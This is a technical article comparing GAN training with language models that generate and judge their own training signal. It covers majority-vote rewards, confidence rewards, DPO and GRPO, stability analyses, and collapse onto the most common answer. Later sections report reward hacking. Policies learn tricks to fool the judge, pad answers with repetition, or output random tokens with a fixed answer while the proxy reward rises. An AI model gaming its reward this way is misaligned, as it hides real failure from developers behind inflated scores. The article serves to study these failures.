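# Failure modes when one model both produces and judges its training signal

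## How a GAN is trained and how a model is trained on its own judgement

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. After a model's initial training, developers often improve it by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers, and adjusting the network's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores usually come from people, an answer key, or a program that runs code the model wrote. In a self-judging loop, they come from the model itself or a copy of it. Because the model then learns from its own scores, a mistake in its judgement can carry over into its answers.

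Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are an older and better-studied case of a network that learns from a learned judge. One network produces samples, typically images, and a second network, which learns from real examples, scores how real they look. GANs often fail in training in recognisable ways, and researchers have proposed many remedies. How much of that experience applies to self-judging language models depends on what changes when the judge is the generator itself rather than an opponent that sees real data.

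### A generator and a discriminator

The design comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, say a picture. The discriminator $D$ takes a picture $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the training data and not from $G$. Both networks work on a single objective, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's push down:

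$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The left-hand term is high when $D$ gives real pictures a score near 1, and the right-hand term is high when $D$ gives generated pictures a score near 0. The generator does not affect the left-hand term, so it can lower the objective only by producing pictures that $D$ scores as real.

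Training alternates between the two networks. On a discriminator step, the program draws a batch of noise and a batch of real examples and adjusts $D$'s weights to raise $V$. On a generator step, it draws fresh noise, passes it through both networks, and adjusts $G$'s weights to lower $V$, keeping $D$ fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step but used one in their experiments because it required the least computation. Fully optimising the discriminator each time would take too much computation and lead to overfitting on a finite dataset.

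For a fixed generator with output distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Suppose dogs make up 10% of the real pictures and 30% of the generated ones, and the generated dogs look just like the real ones. The discriminator's best score for a dog picture is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. If dogs make up only 2% of the generated pictures, the best score rises to about 0.83. A well-trained discriminator therefore gives lower scores to the kinds of pictures the generator overproduces and higher scores to those it underproduces. At the optimum, the two distributions match exactly and $D$ outputs 1/2 for every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if each update can change the generator's distribution directly and the discriminator reaches its optimum every time. The proof doesn't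 apply to real training, which changes the weights of a network of limited size.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a long introduction to GANs, points out that the generator's loss function never refers to the training data, so the generator learns about real data only through the discriminator. The tutorial compares this arrangement to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. GAN training differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in that the generator also receives the gradient of its reward (the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score), and the reward function changes as the discriminator learns.

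Four failures matter for the comparison with language models. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of the kinds of output it should cover, for example many views of the same dog. In cycling, training keeps returning to earlier states instead of settling, because each network's update can undo the other's progress. In discriminator exploitation, the generator finds samples that don't resemble the data but score as real because of a flaw in the discriminator. Loss of gradient occurs when the discriminator rejects generated samples so confidently that small changes to a sample hardly change the generator's objective. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a partial fix for loss of gradient, which is to train $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. The two versions have the same fixed point, but the replacement has a much steeper slope when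 $D(G(z))$ is near zero.

### A language model that scores its own answers

The language-model loop starts with a prompt, and the model samples several answers to it, called rollouts. A judge, meaning whatever assigns the reward, scores each rollout. An update rule then changes the weights to shift the model's policy, its probability distribution over answers, towards the rollouts that scored well. The loop then repeats with the next prompt.

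A GAN's generator gets a gradient from the discriminator because making a pixel slightly brighter changes the discriminator's score slightly. A model trained on its own judgement gets no gradient from its judge because it produces tokens, which can't change by small amounts. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* listed text as an unsolved problem for GANs for this reason. Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty because it needs only the score, but a score of 0 doesn't show which part of the answer to change.

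Researchers have two main reasons for letting the model supply that score. The first is that every new task needs its own answer, test or preference label, and these are expensive in expert fields, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. The second is that human evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find errors in work near or beyond the limit of expert ability. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) went further, arguing that human performance may limit a reward learned from human preferences and that a separate, frozen reward model cannot improve while the language model trains.

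A precursor to this idea was Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticised and revised its own answers against a list of written principles. Much research has followed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classed 340 of them as being about systems that generate their own training data, rewards or teaching signals. Of these, 69% appeared in 2026, although the search favoured recent work. These are mostly published research systems. Outsiders can judge how far the leading companies rely on such loops only from what those companies choose to publish.

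### Verdicts, votes and self-set problems

The most literal way for a model to judge itself is to grade its own written answers. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of tides that a ten-year-old could follow, and the model writes four. A second prompt then gives the same model the question, one of the answers and a marking scheme, and asks for a mark out of five. If the four answers get 3, 5, 2 and 4, the program can use the one marked 5 as a good example and the one marked 2 as a bad one. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* used this design, with one model in both roles. A developer who wants a steadier judge can instead use a frozen judge, which is a saved copy of the model whose weights stay fixed. A co-trained judge's weights change along with the policy. Either kind of judge can give a high mark to an incorrect explanation.

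When answers are short enough to compare, agreement among a model's sampled answers can replace its verdict on each one. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples many rollouts for one question, extracts the final answer from each, and uses the most common answer as the label. A rollout earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times, with five rollouts ending in 408, two in 398 and one in 418. The five earn 1 and the other three earn 0, the same rewards a real answer key would give, since 408 is correct. If five rollouts had ended in 398 instead, they would have earned 1 for a wrong answer.

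A confidence score does not even require comparing rollouts. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a reward can measure how concentrated those probabilities are. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, Intuitor, which calculates the divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution at each step, then averages it over the whole answer. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90% to 10% split scores about 0.51, and a 99% to 1% split scores about 1.61. Other methods use the probability of the whole answer, or reward low entropy, where entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Yang and colleagues warn that, without further calibration, neither quantity should be read as the probability that the answer is correct.

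Training on verdicts, votes or confidence scores requires a supply of prompts. Proposer-solver games generate the prompts as well. A model acting as proposer writes problems, a model acting as solver answers them, and both receive rewards. Typically the proposer gets a higher reward for problems that the solver handles badly. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) sets the proposer's reward at 1 minus the solver's average score, less a penalty for repetition. If the solver averages 0.4 on a problem, the proposer's reward is 0.6. If that problem is one of 20 near-copies in a batch of 100, and the penalty is at full strength, the reward drops to 0.4. A badly formatted problem gets a negative reward. The solver then trains on a selection of the problems, with the score of each answer as its reward.

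These games differ in how many models they use. According to *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), R-Zero trains separate models as proposer and solver, whereas Absolute Zero uses one model for both roles. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies the same scheme to web-search questions, starts its proposer and solver from the same base model.

A more important difference is where the score comes from. R-Zero takes a majority vote among the solver's own answers, so the loop judges itself throughout. Absolute Zero runs code, and the result is ground truth, meaning a check that does not depend on the model being trained. J-Zero falls in between. Its judge starts as a separate reward model (a network that scores answers), and each round retrains it on pairs of answers from the loop. Chu and colleagues rank the answers in each pair by how they were produced, for instance by preferring the solver's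 answer to the proposer's, so the judge does not learn from its own scores.

### From scores to updates

Most of the work on self-judging discussed here uses one of two update rules. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. It minimises

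$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model (usually the policy as it stood before this training), $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the policy back. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is large when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks towards nothing once it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. In the tides example, the answers with marks of 5 and 2 would form the pair. DPO also works with votes: Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*,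 combine majority-vote labels with an online version of it, meaning one that keeps sampling new answers as the policy changes.

Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, needs no pairs. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it as a cheaper form of an older algorithm that had to train a second large network to predict rewards. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

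$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how far a single update can move the policy. In the multiplication example, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the five rollouts that ended in 408 each have an advantage of about 0.77 and the other three about −1.29. Advantages depend only on reward differences within the group, so if every rollout for a prompt earns the same reward, all their advantages are zero. Such a prompt contributes no gradient except through the KL penalty (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025).

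The KL penalty is a cost for moving the policy away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers that the policy itself produces, of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference finds unlikely. With the penalty included, training maximises

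$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

GRPO adds the penalty to its loss as a separate term, while DPO builds it in through the ratios to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty has two purposes, according to Rafailov and colleagues. It keeps the policy near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

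How well it does either depends on $\beta$. For a fixed reward, the best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For example, if the reference model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, a majority vote rewards that answer with 1 and all others with 0. If the vote doesn't change, the best policy gives the wrong answer about 80% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A larger $\beta$ keeps this closer to 60%, but no value of $\beta$ can bring it below 60%, because the penalty only pulls the policy towards the reference model.

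## What changes when the judge is not an opponent

A KL penalty can slow a model's drift towards a wrong answer, but it can't make that answer rarer than it was when training began. A discriminator can, because it lowers its scores for whatever the generator overproduces. This correction relies on three features of GAN training: the discriminator is trained to tell generated samples from real ones, its training batches include real samples, and its weights are separate from the generator's. A model that grades its own answers with its current weights has none of these features.

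### Objective, data and weights

When a GAN's generator exploits a flaw in the discriminator, the discriminator misclassifies the resulting samples, and its next update reduces that error. Self-judging loops have no step that corrects the judge in this way. A frozen judge isn't trained, and a majority vote has no weights of its own to train. When a model grades its own written answers, the update makes the highly graded answers more likely, but the loss doesn't measure whether the grades were right.

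Each discriminator batch also adds evidence about what real samples look like. A self-judge has only what the model learnt before the loop began. The model may know enough to recognise a correct solution that it would rarely write, but the loop adds nothing to that knowledge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), one Gemma model both wrote answers to school maths problems and marked them without a reference answer. The judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs, while accuracy did not detectably change.

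When the answers and the judgments come from the same weights, an update meant to change the answers also changes the judge. Suppose training makes the model more likely to answer 398 to "What is 17 × 24?". If the reward comes from a majority vote, the effect on it is direct, because more rollouts end in 398 and each counts as a vote. If the reward comes from a written verdict, the effect is less certain, but the model will still use the updated weights to judge the next solution that ends in 398.

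Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, explained why GAN training is adversarial. In actor-critic methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) learns to predict the reward they bring. The two normally help each other, since better predictions lead to better actions. Pfau and Vinyals described an environment in which this design becomes a GAN. The actor sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows at random either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 if it showed the real one and 0 otherwise. A critic that learns to predict this reward from the image is a discriminator. The actor must not see the real image, because it could then copy it.

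What the actor draws can't change which image the environment shows, so its expected reward is always 0.5 and the true gradient of that reward is zero. The critic can't learn this from examples and learns only that certain features go with a reward of 1. When the actor adds those features to its images, they start to appear with a reward of 0 as well, and the critic lowers its score for them. The two networks end up opposed because the actor is trained to increase a reward it cannot affect. In a self-judging loop, the policy has full control over its reward, which it can raise by changing its answers and, where the weights are shared, by changing the judge.

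### A toy model of three kinds of judge

A model with two numbers makes it easier to see how these differences affect stability. It is this reference's own illustration, although one setting of it reproduces a published example. The generator's output is a point $x$ on a line. All the real data sit at 0, so $x$ is also the generator's error. The judge gives the output a score of $wx$, which means that a positive $w$ favours outputs further to the right. Training changes both numbers:

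$$\frac{dx}{dt} = w - \beta x, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = cx - \gamma w$$

The generator moves in whichever direction the judge scores higher. The term with $\beta$ anchors the generator, as a KL penalty anchors a policy to its reference model. The term with $\gamma$ damps the judge by pulling its slope back to 0, where the judge scores left and right equally.

The remaining number, $c$, sets how the judge responds to the current output. For a GAN, $c = -1$, because the discriminator learns to score the right-hand side lower if the output lies to the right of the data. For a frozen judge, $c$ and $\gamma$ are both 0, so $w$ never changes. For a judge that drifts towards approving whatever the model currently produces, $c$ is positive.

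The eigenvalues of this system give the rates at which a small error grows or shrinks:

$$\lambda = \frac{-(\beta+\gamma) \pm \sqrt{(\beta-\gamma)^2 + 4c}}{2}$$

If both eigenvalues have a negative real part, the error dies away. If either has a positive real part, the error grows. If they have an imaginary part, $x$ and $w$ rotate around the target.

### The opponent: circles that damping can stop

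With $c = -1$ and no anchor or damping, the eigenvalues are $\pm i$. Suppose the output $x$ starts at 1 and the judge's slope $w$ starts at 0. The slope turns negative and pushes the output left. When the output reaches the target at 0, the slope is at its steepest, $-1$, so the output continues to $-1$. The slope then turns positive and pushes the output back. The pair $(x, w)$ circles the solution forever at a constant distance.

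This is the Dirac-GAN, up to the sign of $w$ and the unit of time. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) built it in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* as the simplest case in which ordinary GAN training fails. Their generator puts all its output at one point $\theta$, their discriminator is $\psi x$, and the objective is $f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$, where the choice of $f$ fixes the type of GAN. They proved that the only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, that the eigenvalues there are $\pm f'(0)i$, and that $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant along every path, so training never gets closer to the equilibrium.

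Those results describe infinitely small updates, and real updates can be less stable. If both networks update at once with learning rate $h$, the eigenvalues of each step have magnitude $\sqrt{1 + h^2 f'(0)^2}$, which is greater than 1 for every learning rate, so the pair spirals outwards. If the networks take turns, as they do in most GAN training, the pair keeps circling. Mescheder and colleagues found that this happens because nothing pushes the discriminator's slope to zero, even when the generator matches the data exactly.

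A penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ on the discriminator supplies that force. The eigenvalues become

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

and both have a negative real part for any $\gamma$ above zero. In the toy model, $\gamma = 1$ turns the circle into an inward spiral that halves the error about every 1.4 units of time. At $\gamma = 2$ the rotation disappears.

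Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to full-sized GANs. With a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, restated these results for a GAN whose discriminator compares each generated sample with a real one. The one-point version has the same equations of motion, so it circles without a penalty and converges with one. (Their eigenvalue formula has $f'(0)$ where it should have $f'(0)^2$, as in the 2018 formula, but the conclusion doesn't change.) The theorem covers only the neighbourhood of the solution, so training that starts further away can still diverge. When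 Huang and colleagues penalised the gradient on real images alone, training diverged early on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image.

### The frozen judge and the approving judge

Training can't circle when the judge is frozen, because the judge's slope never changes. If the slope is 0, the judge is unbiased and the generator stays at the truth. Otherwise the output drifts in the direction the judge scores higher until the anchor stops it at $x = w/\beta$. With a slope of 0.5, the error settles at 0.5 if $\beta = 1$ and at 5 if $\beta = 0.1$. With no anchor, the error grows at a steady rate without limit.

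An approving judge behaves very differently. With $c = 1$ and no anchor or damping, the eigenvalues are 1 and $-1$, and the positive one makes the error double about every 0.7 units of time. An output slightly to the right makes the judge favour the right, which moves the output further right. Damping the judge, the remedy that rescued the Dirac-GAN, does not stop this. With $\beta = 0$, the larger eigenvalue is

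$$\lambda = \frac{-\gamma + \sqrt{\gamma^2 + 4}}{2}$$

which is positive for every $\gamma$. It is 0.618 at $\gamma = 1$ and still about 0.10 at $\gamma = 10$, where the error doubles every 7 units of time. Heavy damping makes the judge's slope small, but the slope keeps the same sign as the error, and no other force pulls the output back. Anchoring the generator without damping the judge fails for the same reason.

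Using both can work, but only if $\beta\gamma$ exceeds $c$. The product of the two eigenvalues is $\beta\gamma - c$, which must be positive for both to be negative. For $c = 1$, setting both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 2 gives eigenvalues of $-1$ and $-3$, so errors shrink. Setting both to 0.5 gives 0.5 and $-1.5$, so errors grow.

| Judge | Neither damped nor anchored | Judge damped only | Generator anchored only | Both |
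|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent ($c=-1$) | Circles | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| Frozen ($c=0$, $\gamma=0$) | Steady drift | Not applicable | Settles at $w/\beta$ | Not applicable |
| Approving ($c=1$) | Runaway | Slower runaway | Slower runaway | Converges if $\beta\gamma>1$ |

A majority vote or a confidence score has no separate judge to damp. The program recomputes the reward from the current policy, so $w$ is a multiple $kx$ of the current output, and the two equations reduce to $dx/dt = (k-\beta)x$. The anchor prevents the runaway only if its strength $\beta$ exceeds $k$.

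Even a stable loop can settle in the wrong place. The anchor above pulls towards the truth, but a real reference model makes errors. If the anchor pulls towards a point $a$ instead of 0, a stable system settles at

$$x^* = \frac{\beta\gamma}{\beta\gamma - c}\,a$$

With $\beta\gamma = 2$, an approving judge with $c = 1$ doubles the reference model's error, while an opponent with $c = -1$ cuts it by a third. An opponent with no damping removes the error entirely, because its slope keeps changing until the output reaches 0. Damping therefore makes a GAN less accurate when its generator is anchored to a faulty reference model.

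The toy model has no sampling noise, and it has only one output, so it can't show a loss of variety. Its scores have no ceiling, whereas a majority vote gives a reward of at most 1, so a real runaway ends with the trained model giving the same answer every time. The toy model treats $c$ as a constant, although $c$ could change during training. If practice at answering also improved the trained model's judgement, $c$ might even be negative for a while without any opponent. The toy model also doesn't cover proposer-solver games, whose opposed rewards make cycling possible again.

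### How a judge comes to approve

Confidence rewards are the clearest case of a positive $c$. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analysed a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Each round has a KL penalty, but it is measured from the model at the start of that round, so the reference moves with the policy. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy in each round squares every answer's probability and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer's share rises to about 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

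Fu and colleagues proved that such a loop is stable in one sense. They tracked the inverse of the probability that the model gives its own most likely answer, averaged over prompts. The influence of a poor starting value fades exponentially over the rounds, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples per round. They offer this to explain why self-rewarding works. But they define the "optimal response" as the answer the model is already most likely to give, so the theorem guarantees only that the model will agree with itself. Whether accuracy improves depends on how often that answer is right at the start.

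A loop can have a similar threshold even when no weights change. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that reuses a bank of its own past work, scored by a lenient grader. Any feedback from the bank to new work adds errors to the bank beyond those caused by leniency alone. The share of errors settles at a limited level if the feedback is below a critical strength, but above that strength the bank drifts towards complete corruption.

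*Enhancing Text Generation with Cooperative Training* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has a generator and a discriminator cooperate rather than compete. The two are separate networks, one writing pairs of similar sentences and the other classifying them. In each round, the discriminator labels the generator's pairs and trains on those it labels with enough confidence. The generator then trains on the pairs the updated discriminator accepts as similar. Both also keep training on their original data, which anchors them. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect GAN generator keeps receiving updates that push it away from the optimum, which is close to the Dirac-GAN argument. Their theorem is that the cooperative generator approaches the distribution favoured by the previous round's discriminator. The generator matches real data only if that discriminator was good to begin with, so the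 method avoids circling but depends more heavily on the initial judge.

### One model in both roles, with real data

A language model can also be its own opponent. In *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) built a GAN called SGALM inside a single model. The model generates a new example after reading four real ones from a dataset, such as maths problems with worked solutions. Changing which four it reads helps provide the variety that comes from random noise in an image GAN. The same model also acts as the judge, reading one example and answering "Real" if a person wrote it or "Fake" if a language model did. The score is the probability of "Real" divided by the combined probability of the two words. If the model gives "Real" a probability of 0.6 and "Fake" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

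Each round has two updates. The judging update raises the scores of real examples and lowers those of generated ones, while the generation update makes high-scoring examples more likely. Because both roles share one set of weights, the model could in principle do better at judging by generating fakes that are easier to spot, or do better at generating by becoming a less accurate judge. SGALM prevents this by holding a copy of the other role fixed when it calculates each gradient.

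The fixed copy removes the incentive to cheat, but the two roles still share weights, so training one changes the other. Wu, Wang and Yao measured this effect by running only the judging update. The distribution of generated examples still shifted, by a total KL divergence of 5.89 over four rounds, compared with 11.92 for the full method. The shift did no harm in this case, and the judging update alone raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 67.95% to 69.83%.

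The table gives accuracy (%) for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model being trained, on GSM8K, science questions (ARC-Challenge) and short Python programs (MBPP). The reported uncertainties are about 1 to 2 points.

| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.95 | 48.04 | 72.37 |
| Self-rewarding with written marks | 68.83 | 48.01 | 73.15 |
| SGALM, generation updates only | 70.58 | 52.58 | 73.54 |
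| SGALM, both updates | 72.71 | 53.02 | 75.10 |
| SGALM with two separate models | 72.65 | 51.65 | 76.26 |

SGALM did better than self-rewarding on all three tests, but the two methods differ in several ways, including the real examples in the prompts and the way the model scores. Adding the judging update to the generation update tests the effect of opposition more directly. This improved results each time, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, but only the gain on GSM8K clearly exceeds the uncertainty of a single result. One shared model did about as well as two separate ones.

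Wu, Wang and Yao also proved that the generated examples match the real distribution at equilibrium. Their proof uses the argument Goodfellow and colleagues gave for GANs, but also assumes that a single model has enough capacity to be both the perfect generator and the perfect judge. It does not account for how updating one role affects the other, or for the circling that Mescheder and colleagues found.

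The experiments did not come near that equilibrium, where real and generated examples would both score 0.5. Before training, the model scored almost everything as real, with averages of 0.99 for real examples and 0.985 for generated ones. After one round, real examples averaged above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2. Real examples from the test set scored much like those from the training set, so the judge had not merely memorised its data. Wu, Wang and Yao could not find the pattern it was using. Generation updates still worked because they depended on differences in score within each batch, and some generated examples scored higher than others.

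The SGALM paper reports no mode collapse, although 28% of the generated maths problems after four rounds began with a bakery. These problems soon diverged from one another, and the model had a similar tendency before training. The generated problems also improved a smaller model's score on GSM8K, from 57.16% when trained on the real problems alone to 59.73% when four times as many SGALM problems were added. Adding the same number of unfiltered problems from the original model instead lowered the score to 54.25%.

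*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes RARO, another shared-weight system with an opposed judge. As judge, the model reads a question with two answers, one by an expert and one of its own, and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. It earns a reward for picking correctly, and when answering, it earns a reward if the judge picks its answer instead. On Countdown, a number puzzle, a small model trained this way scored 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for direct training on the expert answers and 57.7% for training with a program that checks solutions.

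Cai and colleagues also compared shared weights with separate weights. On a set of harder maths problems, the shared model scored 41.3% and the separate models 39.4%, each ±1.9 points. Together with the SGALM result, this suggests that shared weights alone don't make a loop unstable when the judge trains against real examples. Neither experiment can distinguish the effect of opposition from that of the data, because a judge can't learn to catch imitations without originals to compare them with.

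Adding the opponent brought back some of the GAN's problems. Cai and colleagues found that the policy learnt to rotate through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the judge. They countered this by drawing half of the judge's training cases from a store of past answers. Without that store, accuracy on the harder maths problems fell to 35.4%. In poetry writing, the rewards for both roles and the score on held-out prompts could still fluctuate during training, although the score rose overall.

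## Collapse onto the most common answer

Mode collapse in a GAN is hard to spot without comparing many samples. A generator trained on animal photographs may produce only pictures of dogs, but each picture can look real.

The generator's half of the GAN objective explains this collapse. The generator minimizes the average of $\log(1-D(x))$ over its own samples, so while the discriminator stays fixed, it does best by producing only the sample that $D$ scores highest. Suppose cats, dogs and horses each make up a third of the real photographs, and the discriminator currently scores them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. A generator that could choose any mixture would do best with 100% dogs, because the objective does not reward covering cats or horses.

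The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* traced mode collapse to the order in which the discriminator and generator are optimised. If the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step, the generator has to match the whole data distribution. If the generator reaches its optimum first, it maps every noise input to the same point. Real training alternates small steps of each and can behave either way.

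Once every generated picture is a dog, the discriminator's next updates lower the score for dogs. The generator can then score higher by producing something else, although it may switch to producing only cats.

Majority-vote training creates the same incentive without that correction. The expected reward is again an average over the model's own outputs, and it is highest when every rollout gives the majority answer.

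The comparison with GANs is imperfect because a generator that draws only dogs misrepresents the data, while a model that always gives the one right answer to a multiplication problem has lost little. Favouring one answer does harm when that answer is wrong or when the model also gives it to problems it doesn't fit.

### How quickly the majority wins

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how fast the majority's share grows. They idealise each training step by letting the model move all the way to the best policy for the current vote, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ measured from the policy at the start of that step. Every rollout that ends in the majority answer then has its probability multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, and all probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the majority answer has share $p$ before the step, its share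 afterwards is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The rescaling cancels if one looks at odds instead of shares:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

So each idealised step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, which is about 2.72 at $\beta = 1$. Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time, a second 35% and a third 25%:

| Steps | Majority answer | Second answer | Third answer |
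|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the second answer is correct, the model has only a 4% chance of being right after three steps, even though the first answer's original lead was narrow. The update does not adjust for the size of that lead.

The runaway depends on resetting the KL penalty's reference model at every step. If the reference model stayed fixed at the original policy and the vote never changed, the share would stop at 0.64.

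He and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for this update, assuming that the majority answer to a problem never changes during training and that every update makes real progress. The theorem as stated requires only that the majority's share rise each time, but the share could stall short of 1 if the rises kept shrinking, so the proof assumes that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the idealised step. Under these conditions the majority's share approaches 1 geometrically, and with full steps the remaining gap eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ each time. The theorem does not address the relative probabilities of different solutions that end in the majority answer, so a model could in principle settle on one answer and still reach it in many ways.

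To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on single problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On each of the four problems they tracked, the initially most common answer grew from a share of 7% to 15% to more than 98% after 50 steps, and it remained the most common throughout.

A vote among 1,024 rollouts is unusually reliable, though, and the longer experiments used only 8. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the less likely answer wins a majority of 8 rollouts about 26% of the time. When two answers are almost equally likely, chance can therefore decide which one the training amplifies.

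When the vote picks a wrong answer, the update raises that answer's probability and gives any correct rollouts a negative advantage. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* identifies an imbalance between over-rewarding wrong answers and under-rewarding correct ones as one cause of the failure, along with noise in the rewards and their close dependence on the model's own predictions.

He and colleagues extend the sharpening argument to confidence rewards. Unlike a vote, which counts only final answers, a confidence reward covers every token, so it can favour a style of writing as well as an answer.

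### What happens in long runs

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems, averaging over 32 solutions per problem. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the true answers. Later, the proxy reward kept rising while the model's accuracy on the competition problems fell and the rewards themselves became less accurate.

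Better settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, the run lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Raising the number of rollouts to 32 brought collapse sooner, even though a larger vote is less noisy. Identifying the model's most common answer more reliably evidently doesn't help if reinforcing that answer is what causes the collapse.

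Five rewards, each tuned separately, failed in three ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, the token-level measure Intuitor uses, but did not collapse within one pass through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made the answers very short. That reward is the product of the token probabilities, so at 0.9 per token, a 20-token answer scores about 0.12 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003.

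The remaining two rewards are averaged over tokens, which removes the advantage of brevity but creates one for repetition. One rewards low average entropy and the other rewards high average log-probability. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, the next repetition is almost certain, so each copy improves the average. If 50 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 1, adding 150 fully predictable tokens cuts the average to 0.25 without improving the reasoning. Both rewards led the model to pad its answers with repeated text.

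Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model specialised in mathematics, at first gains about as much from majority-vote training on DAPO as from training with true answers. Later its accuracy drops suddenly and completely. The collapsed model writes random tokens followed by the same answer, such as 1, for every problem. Because its rollouts all give the same answer, they all earn the full reward. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delays the collapse, and the model continues to improve over several passes.

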